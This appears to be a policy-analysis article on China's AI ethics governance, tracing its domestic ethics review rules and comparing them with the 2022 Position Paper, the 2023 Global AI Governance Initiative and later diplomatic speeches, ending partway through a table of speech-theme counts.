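# AI Ethics Governance in China's International Positions and Diplomacy

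## China's ethics review system and the documents it presents abroad

China has a national system of ethics review for scientific research and technology development, including artificial intelligence (AI). Universities, research institutes and companies conduct the reviews through their own committees, supervised by ministries and local governments. Since 2022, Chinese diplomats have also presented the government's views on AI ethics to other states, mainly in two non-binding documents: the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (the 2022 Position Paper) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (the 2023 Initiative).

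### The system at home

Chinese policy treats AI ethics as a branch of "science and technology ethics" (科技伦理). The official definition of this term, "value concepts and behavioral norms" that people must follow when they do research or develop technology, comes from the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (the 2022 Opinions), published in March 2022 by the general offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet. AI therefore falls under the same rules as gene editing and experiments on laboratory animals. *企业或需自设伦理委员会* ("Companies may need to set up their own ethics committees"), by 顾, 尤 and colleagues (2023) at the Chinese law firm Han Kun, describes how Chinese ethics review concentrated on the life sciences and medicine before it widened to other research. The basic tool is still a committee that, as in medical research,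 examines a project before it starts and checks on it afterwards.

A scandal in biology led China to create a national ethics committee. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies, to almost universal condemnation. A Party commission on reform approved a plan for the committee on 24 July 2019, according to China Daily's *National science and technology ethics committee* (2019). Peng, Lv and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China*, date the creation of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee to October 2019. Zhang (2026), in *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, gives 2020. The earlier date has better support, since Caixin Global's *How China is sharpening ethics rules for scientific research* (2023) also places the committee's announcement less than a year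 after the scandal.

The Committee has only three subcommittees, for the life sciences, medicine and AI. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a study of biomedical research in China, describes a considerable workload for each subcommittee and recommends working groups for particular technologies.

Under the 2022 Opinions, the Committee guides and coordinates the whole system but has no stated power to approve or stop a project. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs its secretariat. The Committee's member institutions write ethics norms and organise review and oversight in their own areas. Local authorities and the ministries in charge of each sector, such as health or industry, directly supervise the review committees, investigate major cases and report regularly to the national Committee.

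Most of the work happens at lower levels, in the universities, institutes, hospitals and companies that Chinese administrators call "work units" (单位). These organisations carry the main responsibility for ethics, and those working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up review committees. It is unclear how many AI companies this requirement covers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both the 2022 Opinions and the 2023 review rules. Its translation of the Opinions applies the requirement to units working in those fields *or* in ethically sensitive research. Its translation of the rules has "and" instead of "or", which would exempt an AI company whose research is not ethically sensitive.

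The arrangement also leaves organisations to judge themselves. A company's own committee reviews its projects, and the company is the first to investigate its own violations. The 2022 Opinions partly address this problem by telling employers to let committees work independently and by making supervisors responsible for investigating suspected organisations and managers. Penalties for individuals range from an order to stop the project to loss of funding and a temporary ban from government-funded research. Party members also face Party discipline.

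The 2022 Opinions are detailed, but they are a policy directive, not a statute. Their drafters promised laws and more specific norms later. A separate expert committee on AI governance had already issued some guidance specific to AI, the 2021 Ethical Norms, according to the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). Researchers and companies still lacked procedures to follow. The Han Kun lawyers 顾 and colleagues describe the ethics documents of 2019 to 2022 as general guidance, with few rules that anyone could apply in practice.

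### The reorganisation and the review measures of 2023

In March 2023, before that procedure was introduced, China's parliament changed the Committee's status. The National People's Congress' *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023) made the Committee "an academic and professional expert committee" under the Central Science and Technology Commission, a new Party body that decides national science policy. The Committee was no longer a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council, China's cabinet. The restructured Ministry of Science and Technology became the new Commission's executive arm.

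Two official notices from 2023 fit this change. In February, the health ministry and three other bodies issued review rules for life-science and medical research involving humans. The covering notice, the Chinese National Health Commission's *关于印发涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法的通知* (2023), states that the Committee had examined and passed the rules and that the State Council had consented. In September, ten bodies issued general review rules for science and technology. The covering notice for these, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), names only the Central Science and Technology Commission as having agreed. Two notices are limited evidence, and the Committee may well have advised on the second set of rules too. Still, the Committee, which "guides" the system according to the 2022 Opinions, is better understood as a panel of experts under a Party commission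 than as a regulator.

The September rules, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), took effect on 1 December 2023. They supplied the missing procedure and added a second, government-organised review for the riskiest projects. One of the ten issuing bodies was the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

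In an ordinary review, the project leader assesses the ethical risks and, if the rules cover the project, applies to the organisation's committee. The committee has at least seven members, with backgrounds in science, ethics and law, and some of them must come from other organisations. For AI work, they check, among other things, whether the data handling is lawful and whether the algorithms and models are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Two thirds of the members present must agree to approve or reject a project, and they normally decide within 30 days. The committee reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

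Projects on an official list of high-risk activities also need expert re-examination ("reconsideration" in CSET's translation). The organisation must apply to the local authority or sector ministry after its own committee has passed the project. That authority convenes a panel of at least five outside experts, none of whom may judge a project that their own committee has reviewed. The Chinese government's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) require a two-thirds majority for the panel to approve or reject a project, and the organisation's committee then bases its decision on the panel's opinion. Follow-up checks take place at least every six months. The organisation can skip the panel if the state already licenses the activity and ethical compliance is a condition of the licence. CSET's summary of the measures mentions two kinds of AI among the research topics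 of concern: models that can sway public opinion, and systems that make highly autonomous decisions where people's lives could be at risk.

*《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), a commentary in a Chinese medical ethics journal, credits the measures with pioneering expert re-examination. This somewhat overstates their novelty, because the 2022 Opinions had already called for expert review of high-risk projects and an official list of them. The measures set out steps and deadlines for this review. They also have the science ministry publish the list, a task the 2022 Opinions had intended for the Committee. Separate trial measures for AI alone, the 2026 Measures, followed in April 2026.

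### The documents for other governments

China submitted the 2022 Position Paper to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an arms-control treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty's main text is a framework, and its five protocols contain the prohibitions. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind by war. Member states can add protocols as new weapons appear. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) explains that a group of government experts has examined lethal autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2017. This work brought AI onto the treaty's agenda. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 member states as of March 2025, including China.

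Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted the paper in Geneva on 16 November 2022, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2022). Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning presented it to journalists the next day, according to *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2022). UNODA lists it as a working paper, which states one government's views and does not require other governments to sign or respond. AGORA, an online database of AI laws and policies, nonetheless marks the paper as "enacted", and its machine-generated summary describes the paper as prohibiting unlawful uses of AI, although China only urged governments to prohibit them.

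China's ethics paper was an odd fit for the meeting. It covered data quality, privacy and staff training, among other things, and none of its recommendations mentions weapons. The other working paper on UNODA's list for the meeting, from Austria, Mexico and four more states, concerned incendiary weapons. The ethics paper is linked to military matters by its reference to an earlier document, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. The ministry had posted that document in December 2021, during the week of the Convention's five-yearly review conference, so the ethics paper came as a follow-up.

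One reason the venue matters is that disarmament diplomats negotiate about weapons and have no say over whether a software company keeps an ethics committee. China could set out a broad programme for civilian AI at a disarmament meeting without anyone there being responsible for holding it to the details.

The Chinese government's *Working paper* (2025), written for the Convention's meeting of November 2025, lists the 2022 Position Paper on ethics alongside the 2021 paper as part of China's proposals for regulating military uses of AI. This is reasonable, since a general demand that AI stay under human control would, if taken seriously, cover weapons too. But the 2022 paper contains no rule about weapons that another state could hold China to, so it should not be counted among China's arms-control commitments.

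The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control keeps a page titled *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, listed in the same menu as nuclear issues and chemical and biological weapons. The page carries the 2022 Position Paper, the 2023 Initiative and five later documents on AI, the latest from September 2025. Only one of the seven has the military in its title, so the page's placement probably reflects which officials handle AI diplomacy more than any view that AI ethics is a weapons question. The department keeps China's AI positions for foreign readers, while the science ministry runs the review system at home.

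Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the 2023 Initiative on 18 October 2023 in his opening speech at the third Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure and investment programme. The science ministry had published the trial review measures ten days earlier. The Foreign Ministry posted the Initiative's full text on 20 October, addressed to all countries rather than to the members of a particular treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) describes the contents as "China's proposals". No other state had to agree to them, and they placed no legal duty on China. The spokesperson's list of core components did not mention ethics, although the Initiative's full text includes the line "We should put ethics first".

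In the 2022 Position Paper, China claimed to draw on "its own policies and practices", and Zeng (2022), in *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, likewise read it as a statement of China's "vision, practices and views". The domestic rules are public, so readers can check how much of the domestic system appears in what China tells other states, and in what form. Chinese officials might describe their own committees and list of high-risk projects, recommend similar institutions to others, or present only the principles.

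Documents show what China said and when, but they are poor evidence that anyone follows them. Phrases that appear in both the March 2022 Opinions and the November 2022 Position Paper probably came from the earlier text, though China also acknowledged "useful international experience", and some may have come from there. Speeches are better evidence of emphasis, since a minister with ten minutes must leave most things out, and a series of speeches over several years can reveal a change of priorities. But a speech commits a government to little. Issuing a binding rule or signing an agreement commits it to more, and so is a stronger sign of what China is prepared to do. Conduct is harder to interpret, because a government may tighten its review rules for reasons unrelated to diplomacy, and the reviews take place inside the organisations whose projects are under examination, where a foreign observer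 can see very little.

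## What the 2022 and 2023 documents say, compared with the rules at home

The 2022 Position Paper has a short introduction and four parts, on regulation, research and development, utilization, and international cooperation. Nearly all its recommendations begin with "Governments should", even where a company or laboratory would have to do the work.

### Recommendations in the 2022 Position Paper

On regulation, China urges governments to put ethics first and make clear who is responsible for what. It calls on them to develop laws and guidelines on AI ethics, set up ethics review for science and technology, and watch for ethical risks early. The paper recommends "agile governance", which in Chinese policy means adjusting rules quickly as technology changes. It also recommends "tiered and categorized management", which means treating AI systems differently according to their risk and type. China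 calls on each country to build an ethics system that suits its "national conditions", such as its stage of AI development and its culture.

The part on research and development says governments should require organisations that build AI to consider ethics throughout their work, keep AI under human control and make their algorithms secure and explainable. It also says developers should improve the quality of their data and check data collection and algorithms for bias.

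On utilization, China asks governments to ban uses of AI that break laws or ethical standards and to assess products before people use them. It also asks them to prepare for emergencies, arrange compensation, train staff and protect personal data. One fairly specific recommendation is to make it easier for people to withdraw consent to the use of their data. China also says the public should have a right to information and to "meaningful participation".

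In the last part, China calls for all countries to share the benefits of AI and take part in writing the rules. It wants an international agreement on AI ethics, but one that respects the practices of different countries.

The paper recommends ethics review in three of its four parts, but does not specify who should sit on a review committee or what happens when a committee rejects a project. China had not yet finished designing its own review system when it gave other governments this advice.

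### What the paper took from the domestic rules

The 2022 Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and State Council open with five requirements: ethics first, compliance with laws and regulations, agile governance, fit with national conditions, and open cooperation. Local officials reuse this list. Shenzhen's city government (2024) repeated all five in the same order in its own ethics governance plan.

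The position paper's four paragraphs on regulation follow the first four requirements in order, and its part on international cooperation covers the fifth. The match is closest on national conditions. The Opinions tie China's ethics system to the country's stage of development, its "social and cultural characteristics" and the way scientific innovation works. The paper lists the same elements in the same order but applies them to every government. The paragraph on law matches its requirement least closely. The requirement mentions only legal compliance and building a legal system, while the paragraph also covers theoretical research, guidelines and ethics review, which the Opinions address in later sections.

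Some of this could have come from the 2021 Ethical Norms. According to Yang's lecture slides, *Ethical A.I. in China*, the Norms' headings for people who manage AI include agile governance, risk prevention and the correct use of power. The heading on power may be the source of the paper's reference to the "power boundaries" of organisations involved in AI. But borrowing from the Norms would not explain why the paper's paragraphs follow the order of the Opinions.

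An earlier draft of the Opinions helps to narrow down the position paper's source. The Chinese central government published that draft, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, for comment in July 2021. It had only four requirements, and compliance with the law was not among them. The final Opinions include that requirement, and the position paper has a paragraph on law in the same place.

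The position paper's clearest borrowing from the Opinions is its rule on research by teams from more than one country. Under the Opinions, such a project must meet the ethics requirements of each partner's country and pass an ethics review there. The position paper has almost the same rule, with AI in place of science and technology. The rule would stop a team from moving a risky study to whichever country had the weakest review. The July 2021 draft of the Opinions called only for stronger review and oversight of joint research, so the position paper was probably based on the final Opinions or on something derived from them. The position paper omits the next sentence in the Opinions, under which experts chosen by the authorities check the review results of high-risk joint projects.

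The part on research and development is closer to the 2021 Ethical Norms. According to Yang, the Norms address developers under four headings: self-discipline, data quality, safety, and avoiding bias and discrimination. The paper has one paragraph on each, though it puts safety before data quality. In the subjects it covers, this part follows the Norms about as closely as the part on regulation follows the Opinions.

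The Norms are guidance for the people and organisations that work with AI, so they can ask developers directly for self-discipline. The position paper addresses governments instead, so it oddly asks them to "require" developers to "voluntarily incorporate ethics" into their work.

The Norms also give users rights that the position paper lacks. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation of the general provisions, includes the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with AI and to shut down an AI system at any time. The position paper keeps only the general demand that humans stay in control. CSET adds that the Norms set no punishments and do not specify how they will be enforced, so these rights were weak at home too.

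Some phrases came from the 2021 position paper on military AI, which China submitted to the same arms-control convention. Xinhua (2021) reported that Ambassador Li Song called it China's first proposal on the subject. In the 2021 paper, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI, and to keep weapons under human control so that people could suspend them at any time. The Ministry also warned against "premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences". The same words appear in the 2022 paper's advice on research and development, where they apply to all kinds of AI.

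The military paper probably has its own domestic source. It says countries should observe "national or regional ethical norms" when they develop and use weapons. The 2021 Ethical Norms, published less than three months earlier, say people working with AI should comply with "national or regional ethics". The phrase is short, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests Chinese diplomats were already using domestic ethics language before the 2022 Opinions.

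| 2022 Position Paper | Closest earlier Chinese text | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation: priority to ethics | 2022 Opinions, "ethics first" | Same principle; the details on responsibility resemble the 2021 Ethical Norms |
| Regulation: laws and review | 2022 Opinions, compliance with law | Loose |
| Regulation: early warning | 2022 Opinions, agile governance | Close |
| Regulation: national conditions | 2022 Opinions, fit with national conditions | Nearly the same wording |
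| Research and development | 2021 Ethical Norms, rules for developers | Same four subjects, in a different order |
| Utilization | 2021 Ethical Norms, rules for suppliers and users; 2022 Opinions on training and public education | Mixed |
| International cooperation: joint research | 2022 Opinions, oversight of joint research | Nearly the same wording |
| International cooperation: exclusive groups | 2021 position paper on military AI | Similar complaint, new wording |

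Yang likewise found that the Opinions and the Norms already covered most of the position paper, and that the paper's main new topic was international collaboration through the United Nations.

The ideas borrowed from Chinese texts are not exclusively Chinese. Zeng, a member of the expert committee that issued the 2021 Ethical Norms, wrote a week after the paper was submitted that its values were consistent with the recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Many countries' guidelines include fairness, privacy and transparency. The order of the paragraphs and the rule on joint research are therefore better evidence of a domestic source than the values.

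### The meaning of "ethics first"

The Chinese phrase behind "ethics first" is 伦理先行, literally "ethics goes ahead". The Chinese text of the 2022 Opinions explains it as "governance at the source" (源头治理) and an emphasis on prevention. "First" here means beforehand, so researchers should consider possible harm when they plan a project rather than wait until a product is on the market.

The July 2021 draft already contained the phrase 伦理先行 but explained it differently. It required ethics to run through the whole research process and cover every field, but did not mention prevention or addressing problems at the source. The drafters had added both by March 2022. Later writers use the phrase in this preventive sense. 姚, 王 and 陈 (2025), for example, pair it with 预防为主, "prevention as the main thing", in a Chinese journal of medical ethics.

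The Opinions do not rank ethics above economic growth. They ask for "coordinated development" between scientific work and ethics, and they aim to promote innovation and prevent risks together. The official English version of the 2022 paper has "give priority to ethics", which readers could easily take to mean that ethics outranks growth. Zeng's commentary in English goes further and describes ethics as "the fundamental basis for AI governance".

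### From the 2022 paper to the 2023 Initiative

The Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative uses the same four characters, 伦理先行, as the Opinions. The phrase opens the eighth of eleven proposals and is translated in the English version as "We should put ethics first". The rest of that proposal largely repeats the 2022 paper's first paragraph on regulation: governments should set up ethical norms and accountability, define responsibilities, protect the rights of different groups and respond to ethical concerns at home and abroad. It also includes ethical guidelines and a system of ethics review, which the 2022 paper puts in its next paragraph. Because the two passages are so similar, "give priority to ethics" in the 2022 paper is probably also a translation of 伦理先行.

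The phrase's position in the list is weak evidence of how much China cares about ethics. The Initiative does not rank its proposals, so a principle about acting early could appear anywhere among them. The other ten proposals are more informative because they show how much the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had widened its subject in a year.

Three of the Initiative's proposals condense material from the 2022 paper on risk levels and human control, privacy and data, and fairness. Other proposals take up matters that the 2022 paper treated briefly or left out. The Initiative says that countries supplying AI to others should respect those countries' sovereignty and laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. It also supports open-source AI, a greater voice for developing countries, and discussions at the United Nations about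 an international institution to govern AI.

The Initiative also returns to military AI, asking all countries, "especially major countries", to develop and use it prudently and responsibly. This request comes from the 2021 military paper. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs referred to both the 2021 paper and this part of the Initiative when it submitted further views on military AI to the United Nations in April 2025.

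The Initiative's opening proposal draws on an earlier domestic document, the Chinese central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Both documents state, in identical Chinese phrases, that the goal of AI development is to increase the common well-being of humanity, on condition that it protects social security and respects people's rights and interests. Between the goal and the condition, the 2019 text also requires AI to conform to human values and ethics. The Initiative omits this requirement from its opening proposal, though its eighth proposal covers ethics separately.

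The Initiative's Chinese and English texts differ in what China appears to ask of companies that sell AI abroad. The Chinese text calls on suppliers to obey the receiving country's laws and accept its legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖), while the English text mentions only obeying the laws. The Chinese version is stricter, since a supplier that accepts a country's jurisdiction also accepts that its authorities may judge whether it has complied.

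### What China left out and what it added

The Opinions set out to strengthen the Communist Party's "centralized and unified leadership" over science. The four parts of the 2022 paper do not mention the Party or the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. They also contain no list of high-risk research and no counterpart to the domestic penalties. The 2023 Initiative omits all of these too, and the only institution it names is the United Nations.

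Some of the omissions are easy to explain. A recommendation to strengthen the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, for example, would make no sense to a foreign government such as Brazil's. The omission of the list and the penalties is harder to explain, because any government could adopt something similar. The 2022 paper has "tiered and categorized management" instead of a list and "accountability mechanisms" instead of penalties, and a government could accept both without stopping any project.

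The missing list matters more in 2023 than in 2022, because China had published its own list by the time Xi announced the Initiative. The Initiative proposes testing and assessment based on risk levels, but it does not list the AI projects that China considered risky enough for a second review.

The main addition is about access to technology. In the 2022 paper, China urges governments to oppose "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technological development. The Opinions contain nothing like this, though they name scientific self-reliance as a goal, which may reflect the same concern about dependence on foreign suppliers. The complaint came from diplomacy. The 2021 military paper had already opposed "drawing ideological lines" and stretching the idea of national security too far.

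The 2023 Initiative opposes drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups, and expands the earlier complaint by objecting to "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the global AI supply chain. The 2021 Ethical Norms also cover monopoly, according to CSET's summary, but they address organisations working with AI in China, whereas the Initiative objects to monopoly in trade between countries.

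*China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) connects this language with restrictions on advanced computer chips. In 2015, the United States stopped Intel and other American companies from selling high-end chips to Chinese supercomputing laboratories. The Dutch government later restricted exports to China by ASML, which makes chip-making equipment. Qiao-Franco and van Beek argue that such bans exposed China's dependence on foreign technology and gave it the practical aim abroad of escaping these limits and avoiding isolation. They report that many Chinese experts recommend looking for partners in the developing world, where a demand for equal access to technology is likely to be popular.

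Either aim would explain the sentence about exclusive groups, so comparing the documents cannot establish which one mattered more to the drafters. The comparison also cannot show that the documents had any effect. In November 2025, China (2025) submitted the text of the Initiative again, this time to a UN commission on science and technology. This shows that China still stood by the text two years later, but evidence of influence would be a government that changed its rules and cited the Chinese proposals as a reason, or at least a foreign law that copied their wording.

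### The experts behind the wording

Domestic ethics language could have reached the Foreign Ministry by several routes, because the same experts often worked on Chinese policy and took part in international discussions. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice*, Qiao-Franco and Zhu (2022) argue that China's approach to AI ethics comes from a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies. They call this group a "community of practice", meaning people who develop shared ideas by working on the same problems. Government officials lead and maintain the group, so academics and companies contribute to policy without being independent of the state.

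The expert committee behind the 2019 principles and the 2021 Ethical Norms fits this description. Yang lists university professors, a science ministry official, and people from the technology companies Megvii and JD among those at its first meeting in March 2019. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* calls the 2019 principles the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time, and notes that a dedicated expert group drafted them.

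Zeng is the best-documented link between this group and the international discussion. According to Yang, the research centre Zeng leads at the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to the 2019 principles, the 2021 Ethical Norms, and the AI ethics work of UNESCO and the World Health Organization. In his commentary on the 2022 paper, Zeng names the principles, the Norms and the Opinions as China's national guidelines on ethical AI, and says China's own experience inspired parts of the paper. His account supports the textual comparison because he had helped to produce some of the earlier documents. But he was writing in a state newspaper to promote the paper, and he does not claim to have drafted it.

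Some of the connections appeared in print before the diplomats made them. In *Building “AI for Good” Community with Shared Future*, published in August 2022, Zhu and Chen (2022) presented the Opinions' "ethics first" requirement as part of China's contribution to global AI governance and criticised American restrictions on technology for China. The position paper combined the same two themes three months later. Zhu also co-wrote the study of the community of practice, so one of the scholars who described the group was also taking part in the discussion.

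Experts played a similar role in AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, traces China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, to years of work by "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote an idea until officials take it up. That work began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and prominent Chinese experts later took part in meetings such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain.

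The last step, from the experts to the Foreign Ministry, is the hardest to trace. Yang's list for the 2019 meeting includes nobody from that ministry. Diplomats may have consulted members of the committee, asked the science ministry for a draft, or copied from the published Opinions, and any of these would have produced much the same text.

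## How Chinese officials have spoken of AI ethics abroad since 2023

Yi Zeng, the scientist who had promoted the 2022 Position Paper in the state press, briefed the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, at its first meeting on AI. Later in the meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, listed ethics first among five principles. Chinese speeches since then have mostly opened with other themes, such as innovation or the equality of states. Officials have also changed which domestic rules they cite as proof that China is responsible.

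### Three speeches at the Security Council

*2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023) lists the principles of ethics first, safety and controllability, fairness, openness, and peaceful use. Under "ethics first", Zhang asked countries to adopt a people-centred approach and "AI for good" as basic principles, to stop the technology from running away "like a wild horse", in the United Nations record's wording. He said countries should then gradually develop ethical norms, laws and policies that suit their national conditions. His wording on national conditions followed the 2022 Position Paper.

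Zhang made his more demanding requests under safety. He wanted people to be able to halt AI at critical moments and leading companies to make clear who is responsible. He also warned against risky technologies with serious consequences, as the 2022 Position Paper had in its ethical advice on research and development. He did not mention ethics review. In New York he used "ethics first" to describe a general attitude and to invite rule-writing, whereas in China the phrase stands for prevention.

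Fu Cong, the next ambassador, spoke to the Council about AI on 19 December 2024. According to the United Nations record, he summed up the 2023 Initiative in "three dimensions" (development, security and governance), although one of its eleven proposals is about ethics. He mentioned ethics once in his own proposals, alongside humanitarian law, in a passage on preventing AI from becoming a tool of war.

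Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu addressed the Council on 24 September 2025. The official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), begins his recommendations with a "people-centered value orientation" and AI for the good of humanity, the two ideas Zhang had placed under "ethics first". The opening demand had hardly changed in two years, but the summary does not use the word "ethics", though Ma may have used it in the speech itself.

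The next day, at the launch of a UN dialogue on AI governance, Ma offered a different list. The five principles in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025) are sovereign equality, international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and "real actions". The list does not include ethics, but Ma presented it as an application of Xi's Global Governance Initiative, a general programme for reforming global governance, so it is weak evidence of what China thinks about AI ethics.

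### Ethics in the documents of 2024 to 2026

China's annual World AI Conference in Shanghai has produced several texts for foreign governments. The first, the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), warns of unprecedented challenges, "especially in terms of safety and ethics". It encourages countries to set up ethics review "in light of their national conditions" and supports international guidelines on AI ethics. Both recommendations come under the heading "Maintaining AI safety".

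Ethics had a smaller part in the documents that followed. China's September 2024 plan to help developing countries build AI capacity mentions ethical risks only in the last of China's ten commitments. In its April 2025 submission on military AI, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to "refine relevant ethical guidelines" in a sentence that also covers domestic law and training. The submission does not cite the 2022 Position Paper on ethics, though China's working paper on weapons did that November.

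None of the thirteen points in the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 is devoted to ethics. The text that China later sent to the UN opens with the opportunities of AI, innovation, industrial uses and infrastructure. Safety has its own point, while ethics appears in one point on technical standards and another on cooperation between companies. The plan does not mention ethics review.

The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), the host's summary of the event, is similar. Its introduction lists "technology ethics" among the questions that AI raises. Four consecutive points out of fifteen deal with security risks, advanced models, AI agents and criminal misuse, while ethical standards do not appear until point fourteen.

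Part of this decline occurred because Chinese diplomats moved some advice they once called ethical under the heading of safety or security. The 2022 Position Paper recommended "agile governance" and "tiered and categorized management" as ways to regulate AI ethics. The 2023 Initiative moved both into a separate proposal on risk testing. The 2025 Action Plan placed tiered management under safety, and the 2026 Chair's Statement included both phrases in its point on security risks. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so it can cover a wide range of advice.

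China submitted the 2023 Initiative to the UN again in November 2025, which is weak evidence that ethics has kept its place. The Initiative came first among the four documents in the submission, but they were in date order, and the three later texts gave more space to development and safety.

An action plan on international AI ethics governance from July 2026 is stronger counter-evidence. The organisers of that year's conference released it as a separate document on the day Xi opened the conference, and China's industry ministry and others guided its preparation. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the plan calls on countries to act according to their national conditions. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarises the plan in *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Its summary lists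 ethical oversight throughout the life of an AI system, clear responsibilities for developers and users, and open-source tools to explain AI decisions, protect privacy and reduce bias. The plan also covers ethics teaching in schools and safeguards for children, older people and people with disabilities.

That is much more about ethics than the speeches contain. On the same day, China's economic planning agency and other departments issued another plan, on AI cooperation and development. Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) lists its eight areas, starting with data and computing power and ending with AI ethics. Two months earlier, China's main committee for cybersecurity standards had released *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes the guidelines as a principles-based reference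 document that emphasises human leadership over AI.

Development and safety have thus replaced ethics as the leading themes of China's general statements on AI, while specialised documents now cover ethics. The change is smaller than it looks, because ethics had led only briefly. The evidence for its earlier prominence is Zhang's speech and a position paper entirely about ethics.

### The domestic rules that officials cite

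In July 2023 Zhang cited three things as evidence that China was acting responsibly: the government's 2017 plan for AI development, its continuing work on laws and "ethical norms", and the two position papers on military AI and ethics. He gave no details of the norms.

Fu was more specific in December 2024. According to the United Nations record, he again cited the 2017 plan, then the 2021 Ethical Norms, which he credited with "integrating ethics into its entire life cycle", and then China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which he called the first legislation of their kind in the world. He left out the general ethics review measures, which had been in force for a year. This was an odd choice if he wanted to impress the Council, because a review committee can stop a project, whereas the Norms have no penalties.

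Xi Jinping addressed the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), he asked how countries should handle the ethical challenges of technology. His four recommendations concerned innovation, security, respect for different civilisations, and global governance, and none was specifically about ethics. He listed China's domestic measures as "laws, regulations, policies, mechanisms, application norms, as well as ethical principles", all intended to make AI "safe, secure and controllable".

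That list runs from binding law to principles, so Xi may have put ethics last because it has the least legal force, not because he thinks it unimportant. His promises are better evidence of his priorities, because they cost money. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, but no help in setting up ethics review. Three years after Zhang spoke of preventing AI from bolting like a wild horse, Xi hoped that it would gallop like a "fine steed", with "both speed and stability".

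In a speech in Xi'an on 21 August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, cited the generative AI rules, the AI Safety Governance Framework and work on new AI laws (*Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun, 2026). He then repeated Xi's list, again with ethical principles at the end. He did not name the 2026 Measures on ethics review for AI, which were then only four months old.

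Sun may have left out the 2026 Measures because he was speaking about security at that point and chose rules to match. Their trial status is a less likely reason, since he cited the generative AI rules, which are also provisional and officially titled "Interim Measures". The foreign officials in the room, who included the UN's deputy secretary-general, heard about China's ethical principles but not about its procedure for applying them.

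### A count of themes in 794 speeches

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, studied a broader sample than a few prominent speeches, which may be unrepresentative. They collected 794 Chinese-language speeches that China's diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025, all from the website of China's UN mission, and coded passages that dealt with any of seven themes, including AI. Of the 8,451 coded passages, 322 were about AI, or just under 4%.

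They also counted how often AI shared a segment with another theme. There were 412 such pairings, more than the number of AI segments, because one segment could combine AI with several themes. The table compares these pairings with how common each theme was overall, leaving AI out of the total.

| Theme | Share of all non-AI segments | Pairings with AI | Share of AI pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 34.0% | 165 | 40.0% |
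| Governance | 7.9% | 121 | 29.4% |
| Security and military | 23.7% | 54 | 13.1% |
| Society | 23.9% | 36 | 8.7% |
| Economy | 7.6% | 29 | 7.0% |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.9% | 7 | 1.7% |

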